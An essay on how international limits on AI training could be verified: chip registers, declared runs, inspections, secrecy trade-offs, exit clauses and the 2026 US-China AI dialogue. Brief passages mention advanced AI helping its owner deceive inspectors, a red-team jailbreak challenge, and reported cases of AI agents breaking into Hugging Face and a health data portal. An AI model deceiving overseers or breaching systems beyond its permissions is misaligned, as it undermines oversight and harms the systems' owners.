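A limit on AI training is of little use unless each member can tell whether the others are complying. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that verifying compliance need not be harder for AI than for nuclear arms, provided governments prepare well in advance.

### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections

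Baker considered only AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and focused mainly on checks built into the chips. Baker took each objection that governments and companies were likely to raise and looked for a nuclear inspection system that had overcome one at least as serious.

Owners of AI chips would worry that inspectors might steal data or software. But nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their civilian nuclear plants, and Washington and Moscow even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Companies would also complain about the cost, though Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting large data centres at or below what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. AI inspections have no precedent, but they could start small, as nuclear inspections did. International inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered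 all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

These comparisons depend on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without revealing what the chips are computing. They also depend on governments setting up an inspection system early, even one with gaps, and giving it the authority to close those gaps once there is political will.

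Baker considers the objections one at a time, which is a weakness of the method. Safeguards on civilian reactors had to protect commercial secrets, and New START inspections had to protect military ones. A large data centre may hold both, so inspectors there would have to protect both at once.

The nuclear track record also provides less evidence than it appears to. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each of non-proliferation, superpower arsenals and nuclear tests, but those systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Undetected violations would not appear in the record. One detected violation was the development of a banned type of missile, presumably Russia's 9M729, and detecting it did not save the INF Treaty.

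Early, weaker safeguards concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and that defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Both cases suggest that an AI inspectorate would need tips from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers as well as its own instruments.

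### What has changed since 2023

Later work supports Baker's focus on chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips because searching for hidden data centres looks difficult. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could limit the speed of connections between chips to help distinguish permitted use of a finished model from prohibited training. They could also restrict the numerical precision of calculations to separate AI from other computing. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already watches some nuclear sites around the clock.

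Neither of Baker's preparations is complete. The draft treaty assigns the development of better chip monitoring to its own technical body, so governments would have to sign before some of the tools existed. The United States and China have not agreed to even a limited inspection system.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand an adversary with highly capable AI. This problem has no nuclear counterpart, because a hidden warhead cannot help its owner deceive inspectors the way an advanced model might.

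In 2023 Baker expected governments to resist costly verification because AI security was a fairly low priority. That reason has weakened, because by late 2026 AI security had become a subject for summits between the American and Chinese presidents, though they had not discussed inspections in public.

### From chip register to site inspection

In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Daley described an agreement less restrictive than a cap. The United States and China could train models of any size, but they would have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation. Each country would then get some warning of what the other was building.

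The regime would begin with a register of chips that recorded who owned them and where they were. Since few companies make advanced AI chips, inspectors could compare the register with sales records. They would be less sure about chips sold before the agreement. Suppose a country owned a million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and registered 99 percent of them. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the 10,000 unregistered chips could perform 10^24 operations in a little over a day and 10^26 in about four months. By comparison, hiding one percent of the American nuclear stockpile, or 37 warheads, would make almost no difference to the nuclear balance.

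Under an AI treaty, developers would declare their large training runs before starting them. The treaty would have to define what counts as a single run, because developers train models in several stages and sometimes in more than one place. It would also have to assign responsibility when several companies or countries take part. Even an honest declaration would become less informative as training methods grew more efficient.

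Data centres would then keep records of how they used their chips, in a form that would reveal any later changes. A joint technical secretariat would receive narrow reports drawn from these records and compare them with the register. It could also check them against outside signs such as electricity use and heat. The main uncertainty is whether both governments could trust the recording equipment. Designers of the information barrier for checking warheads faced the same problem.

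If the records did not match, the secretariat would request access to the site. The host would be allowed to protect unrelated secrets during the visit, which could leave the inspectors unsure of what they had seen. Inspectors would also be able to visit only the sites they knew about.

Inspectors might arrive too late even at a known site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 12 days, so a two-week dispute over access could outlast the training. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a better standard for access. As Wasil and colleagues describe, a member can request a "challenge inspection" of another member. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected state may not refuse it.

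Daley proposes that the two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what would follow, so they don't have to negotiate the consequences during a crisis.

### Better monitoring exposes more secrets

Khrushchev's dispute with Kennedy over three or seven inspections a year was partly about spying. Daley argues that AI makes this old trade-off worse because the problems feed one another:

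1. One side wants more assurance, so it asks for more data.
2. The extra data reveals more of the other side's secrets.
3. To protect those secrets, the two sides restrict the data, which leaves some doubt about compliance.
4. Opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand more assurance.

AI would make it easier to detect prohibited runs and to discover secrets from the same data. Even total usage figures could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Outages could show how reliable a country's computing is, and an analyst who added satellite images and hiring records could learn much more. The other government could also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools, so nobody can know today how much a report will eventually reveal.

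Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that whether this could work against a determined government is still conjecture.

In the US-China example, the chip register could cause trouble before anyone had recorded a training run. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules on renting them remotely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said days later that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A complete Chinese register would show Washington which of its restrictions were working. China would then be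 helping the United States improve a policy designed to hold China back, and hiding the details of training would not prevent this. The secretariat could keep the register confidential and report only discrepancies, but China would have to trust its staff, some of whom would presumably be American.

The United States has better models, so it has more to lose if monitoring reveals how its laboratories train them. The two governments would therefore want to filter out different information, which supports Daley's view that neither can judge the monitoring only by how well it detects violations.

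But better monitoring can sometimes catch violations without exposing more. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk identified banned missiles while revealing little about permitted ones. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better tools lower the minimum inspection needed to deter cheating, but better analysis of leaked data also lowers the maximum a government can safely allow. Daley does not measure which limit is falling faster, so the argument shows that progress in monitoring can backfire, but not that it usually will.

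A more basic problem is that both sides must want the warning. Daley assumes that neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because the leader would otherwise have no reason to reveal its plans. American officials do not talk as if they share this assumption. A later article in War on the Rocks (2026) quotes Donald Trump saying "whoever wins AI wins". Slogans are weak evidence of what a government would accept in private, but if Trump means it, the example fails however good the monitoring is.

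### What older inspection systems suggest

In April 2026, about 60 arms control specialists and students spent two days at Uppsala University in Sweden analysing a database of past agreements. The results are exploratory, but they quantify some familiar claims.

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, and the number of checking mechanisms and the depth of access have the highest weights, at 2 each. Automatic inspections and coverage of several phases in a weapon's life have a weight of 1.5 each. The independence of inspectors and provisions on satellites and other remote sensors have lower weights.

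| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 59 |
| New START | 57 |
| INF Treaty | 54 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 49 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 |
| Seabed Treaty | 14 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there are large exceptions. The treaty on biological weapons, which could kill enormous numbers of people, has almost no verification. Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains such cases better than danger does. The superpower treaties scored highest because the two sides had similar forces and the same interest in checking each other, while agreements among many states had weaker rules.

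The researchers chose the scoring weights, though their online tool lets users change them. The scores reflect a treaty's written rules rather than how well they worked, so New START ranks second even though its inspections stopped in 2020. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties to be much easier to obtain than deep access to models and training data. Reporting alone would be enough for a warning system like Daley's only if the reports were accurate.

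*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The researchers think a period of unusual trust and shared vulnerability had ended.

The exact counts should be read with some caution because the study lists SALT among the agreements that built up independent inspection, although SALT relied on satellites. The decline could also partly reflect earlier success, since the main treaties on chemical weapons and long-range missiles already had inspectors by 2000. But that success cannot explain why governments failed to replace the INF Treaty and New START when they ended. An AI treaty with inspectors would therefore have to reverse a trend of more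 than twenty years.

The third and most practical Uppsala study, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. Under two-country treaties, the parties nearly always inspect each other. Treaties with many members use an international body about half the time, and such bodies rely on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors do. The study recommends a new AI organisation that would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

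Some of those inspections would start automatically. Treaty members often have the right to demand an inspection of a suspected violator, but the study finds that they don't use it when the suspect has a powerful protector. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make the accusation.

The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose an organisation monitored 1,000 data centres and its system wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each month, causing 120 unnecessary inspections a year. If one site a year violated the treaty and the system had a 90 percent chance of catching it, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. The number of visits would be manageable, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, but each unnecessary visit would expose an innocent site's secrets. A less sensitive trigger would cause fewer false alarms but miss more violations. Governments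 would have to decide how much doubt to accept, and automation would only make them decide at the start, before anyone was under suspicion.

Staffing the inspections would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures would also need frequent revision, because AI abilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

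### Deciding when to lift the limits

The nuclear treaties mostly ended because they expired or a member withdrew. An AI agreement would also need a way to end once it had succeeded, for example if researchers had found reliable ways to control more powerful models. Finke surveyed the exit clauses of arms control, ozone and climate agreements and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement.

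Finke compares several conditions for raising an AI limit. A good condition should accurately reflect whether the danger has fallen, and members should be able to verify that it has been met. It should also leave governments enough freedom and preferably have worked before.

| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for governments | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
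| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The condition that best reflects the danger is hard to write down. In an example Finke gives, people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on such a test would have to specify who did the testing and for how long. Developers would want the test to be easy, while a government that feared falling behind might want it to be impossible to pass.

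Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening them. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. If extraordinary events occurred, a member could leave earlier on four months' notice.

The ozone treaties are a partial model, because governments agreed in 1985 to study the problem before they accepted binding cuts, while Finke's version would impose the limits first. Its weakness is that the limits lapse if the members disagree, as New START's did, so a government that wants unrestricted AI can wait for that to happen. Keeping the limits in force until members agreed to change them would prevent this, but fewer governments would sign.

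Finke bases the four-month notice period on how fast outsiders could catch up. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one takes 12 months. If a country outside the treaty started building, members would have time to leave and respond. Four months is fairly short, less than the notice period in nearly three-quarters of a sample of 86 international agreements. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

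### How fast a country could resume training

A notice period protects the remaining members only if inspectors stay until it ends. After that, or if a government expels them early, how long a prohibited run is delayed depends mainly on what members have done with the chips under the treaty. The table assumes a run of 10^26 operations. The first and last estimates follow from Scher and colleagues' work, and the others are rough inferences.

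| What happens to the chips | What the country would need | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| They stay in use under inspection | To end the inspections and restore fast connections | 12 days with 100,000 H100s, plus any repairs |
| They stay in the country under joint locks | To regain control of the chips | Weeks or months, depending on the locks |
| They go into storage abroad | To recover or replace them | Probably months or years |
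| Members destroy them but keep the factories | New chips | Probably months or years |
| Members destroy both | New factories and chips | Perhaps a decade or more |

A country that leaves a treaty can resume restricted work fastest if it has kept its chips, just as it could rearm fastest with stored warheads. Joint custody would be slower to undo. Finke mentions proposals for one form of it, in which members hold digital keys to each other's AI chips and any member could halt the others' work by withholding a key. Owners could still earn money from their chips while the treaty was in force, but rivals would gain power over a country's businesses and possibly its armed forces. Finke does not assume that governments would accept this.

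A country can seize material stored under inspection on its own territory, as North Korea did when it expelled the inspectors watching its spent fuel and extracted the plutonium. But Ukraine could not recover the Soviet warheads it had sent to Russia. Sending American or Chinese chips abroad would give more warning, but there is no obvious country that both governments would trust to keep them. Expensive chips would also sit idle while newer ones made them obsolete.

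Destroying chips protects less than it seems to if the factories stay open. About 3,200 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year, so a country could do one prohibited run without replacing its whole stock. Destroying the factories too would add delay, but Scher and colleagues rejected that option. Joint locks look like the best compromise if engineers can make them secure. Until then, a treaty that lets members keep their chips has to rely on inspectors who can notice a violation within days.

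### The US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

According to the White House, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to much more modest measures: a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Officials had discussed AI alongside trade shortly before the summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

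The agreement sets no limits and does not let either country inspect the other. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not say which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

The next exchange was due by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent said beforehand that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

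Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said AI must remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's official summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

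The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

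The presidents met the deadline if their own conversation counts as the exchange. English-language news reports up to 28 November mention no separate session between officials and give no indication that the incident channel was operating.

### Whether to start with talks

Starting this way carries the risk that talks take the place of limits. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Such measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Developers would also keep training larger models during the talks. At the fivefold annual growth estimated by the International AI Safety Report, the computing used for the largest training runs would grow 25-fold over two years of talks.

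The dialogue is also not the incomplete inspection system that Baker recommended, because officials who only exchange views gain no experience measuring chips or protecting secrets during a visit. Inspectors of research reactors, by contrast, could check something from the start and build on what they learned.

Supporters can point to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The two governments used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 1987 they added permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks. In 2013 they extended the work of those centres to cyber incidents. SALT I came nine years after the hotline, but it depended much more on satellites and on the Soviet Union catching up in missiles than on the hotline. The hotline was valuable because it helped the two governments avoid misunderstandings, which it could do without arms limits.

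AI could cause similar misunderstandings. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if China believed it.

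Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks current relations may not allow much more than the September summit produced. If so, refusing to accept talks as a first step would not produce a treaty any sooner.

Setting up an incident channel could also leave the two governments with fewer institutions to create later for monitoring training. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its main AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Each government would probably also need technical staff. Daley's declared-run regime would need the same kind of legal duty to report and much of the same expertise.
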